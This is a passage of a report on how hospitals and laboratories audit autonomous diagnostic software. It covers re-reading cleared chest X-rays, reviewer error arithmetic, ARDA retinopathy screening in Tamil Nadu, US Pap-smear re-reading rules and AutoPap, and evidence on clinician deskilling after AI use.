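A CT scan can settle many of these arguments. Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* that panels working from the X-ray alone can miss subtle disease that CT reveals. But CT also reveals things that no reader could have found on the X-ray, and counting those as misses would be unfair to software and radiologists. In their study of 940 patients, radiologists therefore used the CT to establish what was there, then went back to the X-ray to decide whether it was visible. They treated nodules under 6 mm as invisible. The final label still depended on human judgement, and because the readers worked by consensus, the team could not measure how reproducible the labels were. The group was also selected, since a doctor had thought each patient needed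 a CT. Few cleared patients would ever get a CT, which brings back verification bias.

### Why cleared exams are hard to re-read

In the Danish sample, 72 of every 100 X-rays were abnormal, but someone who re-reads exams that AI has cleared may see only three misses in a thousand. People tend to overlook what they are searching for more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. One explanation is that after a long run of normal images, the searcher stops sooner and demands stronger evidence. Vasilev and colleagues suggest that radiologists may miss abnormalities in screening for the same reason, since most screening X-rays are normal, but they did not test this. Sensitivity measured on a typical hospital worklist therefore probably overstates the sensitivity of someone reviewing cleared exams.

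The reviewer also knows that the software found nothing and may go along with it, as the readers in the mammography experiment did, a tendency called automation bias. *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation* cites another experiment, by Bernstein and colleagues, in which incorrect AI results led radiologists to report more abnormalities that weren't there. A wrong all-clear would presumably make them more likely to agree that the image is normal.

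Blinding is the obvious remedy for automation bias. The Danish panels and Aidoc's reviewers all worked blinded, but that doesn't show how much blinding helps. A hospital could blind its readers by returning sampled exams, unmarked, to the ordinary worklist, as described earlier. Cautious software leaves many normal X-rays there. ChestLink flagged 309 of the 429 normal X-rays in the Danish study, so a few returned ones would not stand out. The reader would also see abnormal exams at the usual rate, which should reduce the low-prevalence effect.

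If reviewers instead work through a separate batch of cleared exams, the hospital can mix in X-rays with known abnormalities. Adding 100 of these to 1,000 cleared exams would raise the share of abnormal images from 0.3% to about 9%. It would also let the hospital estimate each reviewer's sensitivity. Someone who finds 75 of the 100 has a sensitivity of roughly 66% to 83%, allowing for chance. The planted abnormalities have to be as subtle as the ones the software misses, because large, obvious tumours would make the reviewer seem more sensitive than they are. The argument for planting exams rests mostly on reasoning like this, so a hospital that tries it should check whether its reviewers actually find more.

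### A thousand exams and an imperfect reviewer

Suppose the reviewer has a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 97%, which are realistic figures. In *Chest radiograph reading panel performance in a Bangladesh pneumococcal vaccine effectiveness study*, an expert re-read a random sample of X-rays that a panel had already judged for pneumonia. Measured against the expert, the panel had a sensitivity of 77.3% and a specificity of 96.3%. In a study cited by *Frequency of Missed Findings on Chest Radiographs (CXRs)*, three radiologists working without AI had sensitivities from 69% to 86% for suspicious lung nodules.

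The reviewer re-reads 1,000 cleared exams, of which three (0.3%) are real misses. On average, the reviewer flags 2.25 of these and about 30 (3%) of the 997 normal exams. The hospital therefore gets about 32 flags, of which about two are real misses.

If the software deteriorates and the miss rate triples, the reviewer flags an average of 6.75 of the nine real misses. With about 30 false alarms as before, the total rises only to about 36. Chance alone moves the total by around six flags in either direction from year to year, so the hospital would be very unlikely to notice the change.

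In general, if *n* is the number of exams re-read, *p* the miss rate among cleared exams, and *Se* and *Sp* the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity, the expected number of flags is

$$F = n\,[\,p \cdot Se + (1-p)(1-Sp)\,]$$

Solving for *p* gives an estimate of the true miss rate from the number of flags:

$$p = \frac{F/n + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

With 32.2 flags, the formula correctly gives 0.3%. With 38 flags, which could easily happen by chance, it gives 1.1%, and with 26 it gives an impossible −0.6%. Re-reading more exams reduces this scatter.

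It doesn't correct for a wrong value for the reviewer's specificity. If the true specificity is 96.5% and not 97%, the reviewer will flag about 37 exams, more than if the software's miss rate had tripled. A hospital could easily mistake a slightly more cautious reviewer for failing software. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. A reviewer who has seen 30 false alarms for every two real misses may start to flag less, and the count would then fall while the software was getting worse. Reviewers' skill can also change over time, and a Polish study of colonoscopy examined this kind of change.

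### What adjudication repairs

The usual solution is to send the flagged exams to a panel. If the panel is always right, it throws out the 30 false alarms and confirms the two or so real misses. When the miss rate triples, the number of confirmed misses triples too, from 2.25 to 6.75 on average. The formula becomes much simpler. If the panel confirms *C* misses, then

$$p = \frac{C}{n \cdot Se}$$

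and the reviewer's specificity no longer matters. The table compares the chances of raising an alarm over one year, with 1,000 exams re-read and a starting miss rate of 0.3%.

| Method | Alarm at | False alarm | Alarm if rate doubles | Alarm if rate triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer | 7 misses | 3% | 39% | 79% |
| Imperfect reviewer, flags counted | 42 flags | 5% | 11% | 20% |
| Imperfect reviewer, flags adjudicated | 6 confirmed misses | 3% | 30% | 67% |

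The reviewer's false alarms make a rise in the miss rate harder to detect, but adjudication recovers most of that loss. If the hospital re-reads 3,000 exams and adjudicates the flags, its chance of noticing a doubled miss rate is about 70%, compared with 79% for perfect reviewers.

The extra work is modest compared with the first reading. Duggan and colleagues had three radiologists read each image once and then hold up to two rounds of discussion, for at most nine readings per image. This settled 88% of the disagreements. For 32 flagged exams, it would add at most 288 readings to the original 1,000. But the hospital would be paying specialists for as many as 1,288 readings to confirm about two misses.

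Other programmes have found a similar imbalance. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (2026), software and radiologists' reports differed in some respect on 546 of 650 scans, and the chest radiologist who reviewed those cases sided with the report in all but two. Either the software was nearly always wrong when it differed from the report, or the radiologist tended to trust a colleague, and the counts don't show which. The expert review by Storey and colleagues likewise confirmed only a small fraction of the disagreements as significant misses.

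Real panels also make mistakes, and even a small error rate matters when there are so few real misses. If a panel wrongly upheld one in ten of the 30 false alarms, it would add three false misses to the two or so real ones. Requiring a CT scan before confirming a miss would prevent some of these errors, but it would mean calling patients back for a scan that most don't need.

Adjudication also doesn't help with the quarter of the misses that the first reviewer overlooked, because nobody sends those to the panel. If the hospital has measured the reviewer's sensitivity with planted exams, it can correct the miss rate by dividing by that sensitivity, but it still won't know which patients were missed. Having two people read every cleared exam in the sample would raise the combined sensitivity to about 94% if their errors were unrelated, but they usually are related, since a faint nodule behind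 a rib is difficult for everyone. It would also double the first-stage reading and nearly double the number of flags.

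## Re-reading a fixed share of results in Indian eye screening and American cervical screening

As the chest X-ray example showed, re-reading a sample of normal results can measure how often the first reading is wrong, but it finds few of the patients whose disease was missed. A random tenth of the results contains about a tenth of the misses, so even a perfect re-reader leaves about nine in ten undiscovered. Multiplying the number found by ten still gives a fair estimate of the total.

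Two screening programmes have re-read a fixed share of results for years. In southern India, American eye doctors regrade about 1% of the photographs that Google's software has assessed. In the United States, federal rules require laboratories to re-read at least 10% of negative cervical smears.

### A quarterly sample in Tamil Nadu

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye. Doctors screen for this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, with photographs, because early treatment can save a patient's sight. In 2018 the Indian hospital group Aravind Eye Hospitals joined with Google and its affiliate Verily to use ARDA, software that grades these photographs. ARDA has since screened more than 600,000 people in the state of Tamil Nadu. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) examines its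 accuracy in routine use.

ARDA grades retinopathy as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative (the worst stage, in which fragile new vessels grow). It also checks for macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. Patients get a referral if either eye shows macular oedema or at least moderate retinopathy, or if ARDA can't grade the photographs.

At the large hospitals, ophthalmologists always examined patients' eyes themselves. At the vision centres, technicians did the examination and an ophthalmologist reviewed the case remotely. At the diabetes clinics, patients had only the photographs and ARDA's grade. So only the diabetes clinics relied on autonomous reading, with no local doctor to check a wrong all-clear.

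The sampling worked the same way everywhere. About once a quarter, the team drew roughly 400 random images from all uses of ARDA. Three ophthalmologists, from a pool of 20 in the United States, graded each image and tried to settle any differences. The study kept only images on which all three reached a consensus, which left one image each from 4,537 Aravind patients screened between January 2019 and July 2023. Brant and colleagues call this an approximate 1% sample. (It is closer to 0.8% of 600,000.)

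| | Severe or proliferative retinopathy | Any sight-threatening disease, including macular oedema |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition, according to the panel | 146 | 398 |
| Sensitivity | 97.0% | 95.9% |
| Specificity | 96.4% | 94.9% |
| Share of these patients whom ARDA would not have referred | 0% | 3.7% |

The 0% refers to missed referrals. ARDA wrongly graded four of the severe cases as moderate, but a moderate grade still leads to a referral. From this, the team estimated that ARDA had referred at least 22,200 people with severe or proliferative disease since 2019. But finding no misses among 146 patients is compatible with a true miss rate of about 2%, which would mean some 450 people missed.

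The misses in the last column were all cases of macular oedema. There were about 15 such patients out of at most 2,900 whom ARDA would have cleared, so the miss rate among cleared exams was roughly 0.5%. If the sample is representative, ARDA missed sight-threatening disease in the photographs of about 2,000 people in the whole programme, and the sample identified about 15 of them. The number who went without care must be lower, since some would have been referred because of the other eye and others saw an ophthalmologist anyway.

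The main results pool all 45 sites. On average, each site contributed about 100 images and three severe cases, far too few to show whether ARDA was worse in one clinic than another. There were also too few severe cases, about eight per quarter, to show whether its performance changed over time. Brant and colleagues did find that older patients were harder to screen. ARDA couldn't grade the image in 32.5% of people over 60, against 14.9% of younger people. It also rejected 21% of all images, while the ophthalmologists on the panel rejected 13%. The extra rejections take up doctors' time, but they don't give anyone a false all-clear.

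The accuracy figures are probably somewhat flattering. Images on which three specialists can't agree are likely to be hard for software too, and the study left them out. The panel also worked from the same photographs as ARDA. Macular oedema shows up better on optical coherence tomography, a scan of the retina in cross-section, which screening sites don't have, so the graders inferred it from fatty deposits near the centre. The cameras also cover only part of the retina, and neither ARDA nor the panel could see disease outside the picture. (The authors included staff of Google and Verily, though the random sampling limits how much that could matter.)

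Because the sample came from all images, about one in ten of the images the graders could assess showed sight-threatening disease, which should have reduced the low-prevalence effect. The drawback is that the graders spent part of their time on images ARDA had already flagged.

Brant and colleagues acknowledge that using a panel was expensive, but a single routine grader would have been a poor substitute. In an earlier Thai study of the same software, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, the screening programme's human graders caught 74% of the cases that needed referral, while the software caught 97%.

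### What the American rule requires

For a Pap smear, a doctor or nurse collects cells from the cervix and a laboratory puts them on a glass slide. A cytotechnologist, a technician trained to recognise abnormal cells, searches the slide under a microscope for signs of cancer or its precursors. The re-reading rule began as a check on these human first readers.

The American re-reading rule followed a scandal in which some laboratories had to close because of poor work, including a high proportion of missed abnormalities, according to the CDC, the American public health agency. A 1988 law, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments, brought closer federal scrutiny. The current regulation, published in the eCFR, requires a senior colleague to review at least 10% of the cases that cytotechnologists have called negative. The sample must include both randomly chosen cases and cases from women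 with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer. The laboratory can't report the results of these cases until the review is finished, so any errors it finds are corrected before they reach the patient.

The laboratory also uses the re-reading to judge individual cytotechnologists. It sets each person's daily slide limit partly based on the errors found and reassesses it at least every six months. The limit may never exceed 100 slides.

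The regulation requires other checks besides the sample. Laboratories must compare smears that suggest cancer or a high-grade lesion (a serious precursor of cancer) with the biopsy, if they have it. When a woman has such a result, they must also re-examine all her negative smears from the previous five years that they still hold. This checks for errors among the women for whom an error would have mattered most.

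### How many missed abnormalities re-readers found

CDC's *Appendix A. False Negatives and False Negative Rates (FNRs)* collects studies in which laboratories re-read negative smears. A later Thai survey, *False-Negative Rate of Papanicolaou Testing*, covered 124 laboratories that re-read a random 10% of their negative slides between 2010 and 2014. The last row of the table comes from the Thai survey, and the other rows come from the CDC appendix.

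| Which negative smears | Number re-read | Share found abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, independent laboratory, 15 years | over 1,000,000 | 0.3–0.7% |
| Random sample, university laboratory | 2,124 | 0.2% |
| Random sample, state laboratory, one year | not given | 0.7% |
| High-risk patients, same state laboratory | not given | 1.5% |
| Smears from the five years before a high-grade or cancer diagnosis, same state laboratory | not given | 13.6% |
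| Random 10%, Thai national survey | 330,075 | 0.63% |

At the state laboratory, the look-back found errors about twenty times as often as the random sample. This doesn't mean the random sample missed most of the errors, because women who later turned out to have a serious lesion are much more likely to have had abnormal cells on an earlier slide, and a re-reader who knows the diagnosis searches harder. Checks that start from later diagnoses are good at finding important mistakes, but on their own they are a poor guide to how often a laboratory makes them, so the CDC says that an accurate error rate has to come from random re-reading.

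The CDC also warns that some authors confused the share of negative smears that turn out to be abnormal with the false-negative rate, which is the share of all abnormal smears that the laboratory missed. The first corresponds to the miss rate among cleared exams, and the second equals 100% minus the sensitivity. In the laboratory with over a million re-read slides, the first was 0.3–0.7% and the second 4–11%. This confusion and the different ways of choosing smears help explain why published false-negative rates ranged from under 1% to 93%.

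The Thai survey gave the country a usable estimate of its national error rate, but it could catch errors only in the smears that were re-read. The re-readers found about 2,100 abnormal smears. If the laboratories did re-read a tenth of their negatives, the other nine tenths contained roughly 19,000 more, and the survey did not help the women they came from.

### The case for a quick look at every slide

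Critics of the 10% rule have mostly judged it by the errors it catches. Arbyn and Schenck, in *Detection of false negative Pap smears by rapid reviewing. A metaanalysis*, compared it with rapid reviewing, a brief second look at every slide that the first reader didn't call positive. They pooled 14 studies of rapid reviewing and seven sets of older data on full re-reading. Their averages give the following results for a laboratory with 100,000 negative smears.

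| | Slides re-examined | Extra abnormal smears found | Extra high-grade lesions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick look at every slide | 100,000 | 180 | 20 |
| Full re-read of a random 10% | 10,000 | about 38 | 2 or 3 |

A full re-read finds about twice as many abnormalities per slide as a quick look, but it covers a tenth as many slides. Only about one in eleven suspicions raised by the quick look proved right.

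A quick look at every slide also takes longer than fully re-reading a tenth of them. At the legal maximum of 100 slides in an eight-hour day, re-reading 10,000 slides takes 800 hours. Cytotechnologists at McGill University's laboratory in Montreal spent 45 to 90 seconds on a quick look, according to *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (2009), so 100,000 slides would take 1,250 to 2,500 hours. If the aim is to catch abnormalities, finding nearly five times as many is still worth two or three times the work.

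The McGill paper makes the more damaging criticism that the 10% re-read doesn't measure errors well either. Most American laboratories used re-reading to calculate their sensitivity and got figures well above 95%, while large blinded studies put it at around 80%. The laboratories' figures were higher because re-readers miss abnormalities on the same slides as the first readers. In one trial, re-readers found only 30% of the missed abnormalities when even the mildest category counted, and none of the more serious ones (of which there were probably few).

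If a re-reader finds 30% of the misses, re-reading a tenth of the slides catches 3% of them, and the estimated miss rate is about a third of the true rate. In the laboratory with a million re-read slides, correcting for this would raise the false-negative rate from 4–11% to about 12–29%, a range that includes the 20% implied by the blinded studies. This is a rough check, because the 30% comes from a different set of slides, but it suggests the correction is about the right size. It also suggests the 75% sensitivity assumed earlier for re-reading cleared chest X-rays may be too high.

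McGill's remedy was to do the quick look first. A cytotechnologist glanced at each of 51,792 slides and recorded whether it looked abnormal, then a different one read it fully without knowing that answer. Pathologists decided the cases that either had marked. Because the quick reader had also seen every slide that the full reader called abnormal, the laboratory could work out how often the quick reader missed abnormal slides.

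Suppose the full reading finds 90 abnormal slides and the quick reader had marked 45 of them, so the quick reader catches about half of all abnormal slides. If the quick reader also marked five that the full reading missed, the full reading probably missed about ten in total. Its sensitivity is then 90 out of 100, or 90%, whereas counting only the five known misses would give 95%. This assumes that a slide missed by one reader is no more likely to be missed by the other. If both tend to miss the same faint cells, the true sensitivity is lower.

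This method put the laboratory's sensitivity at 85% in one eight-month period and 88% in the next, while individual cytotechnologists ranged from 64% to 100%. A hospital could use the same method to check imaging software. Radiologists would read a random sample of all incoming exams without seeing the software's answers. The hospital could use the exams that the software flagged to estimate how accurate the radiologists are, then correct the count of misses among the exams it cleared. It wouldn't need to plant any abnormal exams.

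The McGill team also tested whether a measure that takes much less work, the share of slides each cytotechnologist called abnormal, could replace rereading. When the laboratory's sensitivity was 85%, people who called fewer slides abnormal tended to miss more (a correlation of 0.83). The correlation was 0.28 in the second period, and it disappeared in a subgroup with 95% sensitivity. The study is weak evidence about drift because it involved only 11 to 15 people and compared them with each other instead of following one reader over time. But it adds to the earlier doubts about automatic signals, such as the share of exams flagged, which can miss a small loss of sensitivity.

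### What defenders say

The rule's defenders have cited cost and practicality. In the 1990s the main alternative was PAPNET, a computer system that picked out suspicious-looking cells on negative slides for a person to recheck. In a review of PAPNET, Chang and Blank concluded that its small reduction in missed abnormalities didn't justify its cost per patient, which was much higher than that of the 10% re-read.

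A smaller study, *Weekly rescreening of 10% of the total cervical Papanicolaou smears*, called the practice worthwhile after nine months. Re-readers checked 3,097 of 31,914 slides and disagreed with the first report on 29. The first report was wrong on seven of those and the re-readers were wrong on two. The scheme was cheap and showed that the laboratory's first reports were mostly sound, as far as re-readers could see.

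The quick look's advantage may also depend on the type of slide. An American laboratory tried it on 3,567 of the newer liquid-based slides, where the cells are spread more evenly, and it did no better than the 10% re-read.

Re-reading may also make human readers more careful, which these counts don't measure. A cytotechnologist who knows that a colleague will check a tenth of the negatives, and that errors can lower their daily slide limit, has a reason to be careful with all of them. Software doesn't read more carefully because somebody may check it, so re-reading a sample of its results is useful only for finding errors and measuring performance.

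Laboratories can find more errors per slide by choosing higher-risk patients, as the regulation requires for part of the sample. But mixing random and high-risk cases overstates the error rate unless the laboratory analyses the two groups separately. Targeting also becomes less useful as other tests improve. Many laboratories re-read negative smears from women who tested positive for the human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes most cervical cancer. In *Rescreening of high-risk HPV positive Papanicolaou tests initially screened as negative*, Narkcham and Thrall (2021) examined 3,618 such smears with follow-up biopsies and judged the procedure low-yield now that laboratories can identify the type of virus. A positive virus test can lead to a biopsy whatever the smear shows.

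### AutoPap and the slides that nobody reads

In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed a machine, NeoPath's AutoPap, to clear cervical smears on its own. AutoPap scanned slides and ranked them by how likely they were to contain abnormal cells. The FDA had first approved it in 1995 only for re-checking slides that a person had already called normal, according to the agency's *Neopath, Inc.; Premarket Approval of the AutoPap 300 QC System* (1996).

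NeoPath then applied to use AutoPap as the first reader. In September 1996 the FDA's advisers recommended against approval and asked for prospective studies comparing AutoPap with ordinary human reading, according to The Gray Sheet's *In Brief*. The company ran a trial with more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath’s AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* reported that AutoPap had fewer false negatives and false positives than current practice. The finding that human re-readers catch only 30% of misses came from the same trial. The advisers then voted 8–0 in favour, with conditions, according to The Gray Sheet.

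The approval of 5 May 1998, as copied in beudamed's *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, lets AutoPap identify up to 25% of successfully processed slides as "requiring no further review". AutoPap must also select at least 15% of all processed slides for a second manual review. Laboratories may not use it on slides they have designated high risk.

In a laboratory with 100,000 eligible slides, AutoPap could therefore clear up to 25,000. Cytotechnologists would read the other 75,000, and at least 15,000 of those would get a second reading. That is more re-reading than the 10% rule requires, and it concentrates on the slides AutoPap rates as highest risk. But the second readings cover only slides that a person has already read, not the ones AutoPap cleared. They can catch people's mistakes, but they can't show how often AutoPap is wrong when it clears a slide.

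Read literally, the 10% rule doesn't fill this gap, because it covers cases that qualified individuals have interpreted as negative, and no individual has interpreted a slide that AutoPap cleared. The regulation separately requires laboratories to follow the manufacturer's instructions for automated devices. The five-year look-back does apply, because it covers all of a woman's negative smears, whether a person or a machine read them. So the approval terms and the regulation together check the cleared slides mainly through later diagnoses, with no random sample to estimate how many abnormal slides were missed.

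Regulators could accept re-reading only a share of results more easily for cervical smears than for chest X-rays. Cervical cancer has a long early phase in which treatment works well, and Chang and Blank argue that this makes up for the test missing about 20% of abnormalities. If each smear had an independent 20% chance of missing a lesion, two in a row would miss it only 4% of the time. A patient whose pneumonia is missed on a chest X-ray doesn't get another routine X-ray a year later.

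According to *The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology*, AutoPap became the BD FocalPoint Slide Profiler under a new owner, and the FDA cleared it for liquid-based slides in 2001. The FDA was still approving changes to its hardware in November 2021, as beudamed's *P950009 S025* shows. Its long time on the market is weak evidence that it wrongly cleared few slides, since nobody had to re-read a sample of the slides it cleared.

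The newer AI for cervical slides has a more limited role. The FDA's *TPLC* database defines it as software that selects areas of interest on a digital slide to help the reader interpret it. With Hologic's Genius system, which the FDA reviewed in this category, a person still interprets every slide.

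## A Polish colonoscopy study of skill after working with AI

Cytotechnologists who re-read negative smears spend most of their day on other smears, most of them normal, so they stay in practice. Radiologists who check autonomous software would get less of this practice, because the software would read many of the normal exams they used to read. If they became worse at telling normal images from nearly normal ones, hospitals would be judging the software against a declining standard. Losing skill at a task that a machine takes over or assists with is called deskilling, and the best-known evidence of it in medicine comes from colonoscopy.

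During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen while the doctor looks. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates tend to have fewer bowel cancers later.

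In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 as part of a trial. After that, the date determined whether a colonoscopy was done with AI. The team compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after it, leaving out each centre's first 100 procedures after the change. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average.

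| | Before AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The rate without AI fell at all four centres, by 6 percentage points overall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the patients were comparable, the doctors missed adenomas in about a fifth of the patients in whom they would previously have found one. Most of the missed adenomas were probably small or early, since the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy didn't change.

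### Lost skill or a busier winter

The study did not randomise the introduction of AI and had no comparison centres without it, so anything else that changed around the New Year could explain the fall. The biggest change was in workload. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors who do that many more procedures may inspect each bowel more quickly, and the team had no data on inspection times.

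The detection rate on AI days was also lower than before AI arrived, although the difference could be due to chance. In a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raised the rate by 8 points, so one would expect the rate on AI days to be higher than before. Hurried doctors, different patients, or a real loss of skill that the software only partly made up for would explain why it wasn't.

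The patients had changed too. More of them were men, who have more adenomas, but they were also slightly younger. Age mattered most, with the odds of finding an adenoma 3.6 times as high in patients over 60. After the team adjusted for age group and sex, the odds were still 31% lower after AI was introduced. They couldn't adjust well for the reason for the colonoscopy, which was unknown for more than a third of the patients.

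Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors would hardly change in a few months for reasons other than AI. But the doctors' experience also makes it surprising that AI could erode decades of skill so quickly. A lapse in attention is easier to believe, and the team proposes something similar, that doctors who rely on the software become less motivated and less focused when it is off. They cite an experiment with mammograms in which readers detected less when they expected help from a computer.

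In a letter to the journal under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) treated the decline as real but not necessarily bad. They argued that when a tool reliably does part of a task, doctors practise that part less and attend to other things, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. Replying to this and two other letters, Budzyń and two co-authors called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for trials to establish whether the effect is genuine.

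### Norway and Japan

An October 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI in only one study, the Polish one. Two other groups have looked for deskilling in colonoscopy and not found it.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. (Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.) They counted how often a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% after its removal. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then to 36.3% without it, which was not reliably different from their starting rate. For the experienced doctors, the results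 are compatible with a fall to about 23%, so they rule out a very large loss but not a moderate one.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided performance, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The effect may therefore wear off once doctors stop using AI.

The Japanese results don't fit this explanation easily. Taishi Okumura's team equipped half of a hospital's colonoscopy rooms with AI, and the doctors worked in both kinds of room for three years (*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, 2025). They alternated, as in Poland, yet their detection without AI didn't decline. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before AI even kept improving. But over three years, ordinary experience could have hidden a loss of skill. In its *Reply to Henry and East*, the team concluded that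 the deskilling studies differ too much in design for a definitive answer.

AI assistance may make doctors less attentive when it is switched off, but the evidence is limited to one before-and-after study, and two other studies found no such effect.

### What happens to radiologists who see fewer normal exams

The Polish doctors still examined every patient themselves. Autonomous reading is a bigger change, because radiologists never see the exams that the AI clears. A study of accountants may be a closer comparison. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a firm's accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade and, when it was taken away, had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. But accounting has little to do with perception, so radiology needs its own evidence.

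How much practice radiologists lose depends on the software's operating point. In the earlier example of 10,000 X-rays, the software cleared half of the normal ones, which raised the share of abnormal exams on the radiologists' list from 20% to 33%. If it cleared 90% of the normal ones at the same sensitivity, the share would be 71%. The few normal exams left would also be unusual, because they would be the ones the software rated as suspicious. Nash and colleagues also expect the remaining work to be more tiring and therefore to lead to more errors.

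Radiologists seem to judge images differently when disease is common. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, took 758 old Swedish screening mammograms, half from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. In the original screening, where cancer is rare, radiologists had caught 61% of these cancers with a specificity of 98%. When study radiologists read the same mammograms as one list, without being told how many cancers it contained, they caught 81% with a specificity of 67%.

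The researchers think the readers gradually noticed how common cancer was and unconsciously lowered their threshold. The readers also lacked the earlier mammograms and patient histories that help to rule out cancer, so the case mix may not explain the whole difference. In breast screening, autonomous reading would produce lists with a far smaller share of cancers than the half in this study. Still, the result is a problem for simulations such as *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, which calculated that removing the 47% of mammograms with the lowest AI scores would leave radiologists' accuracy unchanged. That simulation assumed that radiologists would go on reading the same way.

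The research on reading volume is less consistent. *A machine learning model based on readers' characteristics to predict their performances* cites eight studies that found no link between volume and sensitivity and only five in which busier readers caught more cancers. Clerkin, Brennan and colleagues (2023), in *Radiography advanced practitioners' clinical background*, found that sensitivity varied strongly with volume, but tested just 22 British readers on 60 cases. Regulators still assume that practice matters, and require readers of mammograms to read at least 5,000 a year in European countries, 2,000 a year in Australia and 960 every two years in the United States.

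*Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* is more useful here. Radiologists who didn't routinely read mammograms were as sensitive as those who did, but had lower specificity. Among routine readers, reading more or fewer than 5,000 a year made no difference. The study compared different radiologists and didn't follow anyone who stopped reading, but it suggests that lack of practice weakens the ability to recognise a normal image, and that a modest amount of practice may be enough to keep it.

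Trainees must first acquire this ability. In *Interpretation difficulty of normal versus abnormal radiographs using a pediatric example*, Boutis, Cano and colleagues (2016) had about 130 people, mostly medical students, classify children's ankle X-rays. Abnormal images were harder on average, but some normal ones were among the hardest, for instance when a young child's growing bone looked like a fracture. Yet teaching collections consist mostly of abnormal images. One radiologist in *Social networks and expertise development for Australian breast radiologists* also said that academic training doesn't usually cover reading normal cases. Until now, trainees have made up for this through ordinary work, part of which autonomous software would take over.

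### When the reviewer drifts

The earlier example of 1,000 re-read exams and about 32 flags was based on a constant reviewer sensitivity of 75% and specificity of 97%, but both may change from year to year.

| What has changed | Real misses flagged | Normal exams flagged | Total flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.3 | 29.9 | 32 |
| The software's miss rate triples | 6.8 | 29.7 | 36 |
| The reviewer's specificity slips to 96% | 2.3 | 39.9 | 42 |
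| The miss rate triples and the reviewer's specificity rises to 97.5% | 6.8 | 24.8 | 32 |

A one-point drop in the reviewer's specificity adds ten flags, more than twice as many as a tripling of the software's misses would add. If the hospital still assumed a specificity of 97%, it would calculate a miss rate of 1.7% instead of the true 0.3%. At 20,000 cleared exams a year, it would think the software was missing about 340 patients instead of 60. With the alarm still set at 42 flags, the hospital would suspect the software in about half of such years.

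A half-point change in the other direction, in the last row, completely hides a tripling of the software's misses.

Differences of this size are ordinary. *Screening mammography* covers 54,808 Danish women whose mammograms were each read by two radiologists. The first readers had a specificity of 97.1%, or 28.5 false alarms per 1,000 women, and the second readers had a specificity of 97.6%, or 23.6 per 1,000. Replacing a reviewer like the second group with one like the first would by itself increase a hospital's flags by about as much as a tripling of the software's misses.

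It is also hard to predict which way a reviewer will drift. Someone who spends the day on a list full of disease may carry a low threshold over to the cleared exams and flag too many, but the steady run of false alarms pushes them toward flagging too few.

Hospitals that use AI only as an aid have the same problem. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 American and European radiologists for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* and found that the most common monitoring method was comparing the software's results with the radiologists' reports by hand. If the radiologists' threshold shifted, they would disagree with the software more often, and the software would seem to have got worse.

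### Keeping reviewers in practice

Mori told Lenharo that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now", so the case for each remedy rests mostly on reasoning.

Sending every flag to a panel, as described earlier, protects the count of confirmed misses from a drift in the reviewer's specificity but not from a loss of sensitivity. A drop proportional to the fall in detection in the Polish study would take the reviewer's sensitivity from 75% to 59%. If the software's miss rate then doubled, the chance of reaching the alarm level of six confirmed misses in a year would be 15% instead of 30%.

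Test images with known answers can reveal such a decline. A reviewer who normally finds 75 of 100 planted abnormalities would find about 59 after the decline. If the hospital acted whenever a reviewer found 67 or fewer, it would catch a decline of this size about 95% of the time, with a false alarm in about 4% of years. Specificity is much harder to test. To have an 80% chance of noticing a drop from 97% to 96%, a hospital would need each reviewer to read about 2,000 normal test images, twice as many exams as the audit itself. Combining planted abnormalities with a panel is therefore better than running a large test of everything.

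The hospital should mix the test images into ordinary work, a few at a time. Readers in a test session with many abnormal images may, like the Swedish radiologists, lower their threshold for calling an image abnormal, and the hospital would then measure a higher sensitivity than they have on a normal day.

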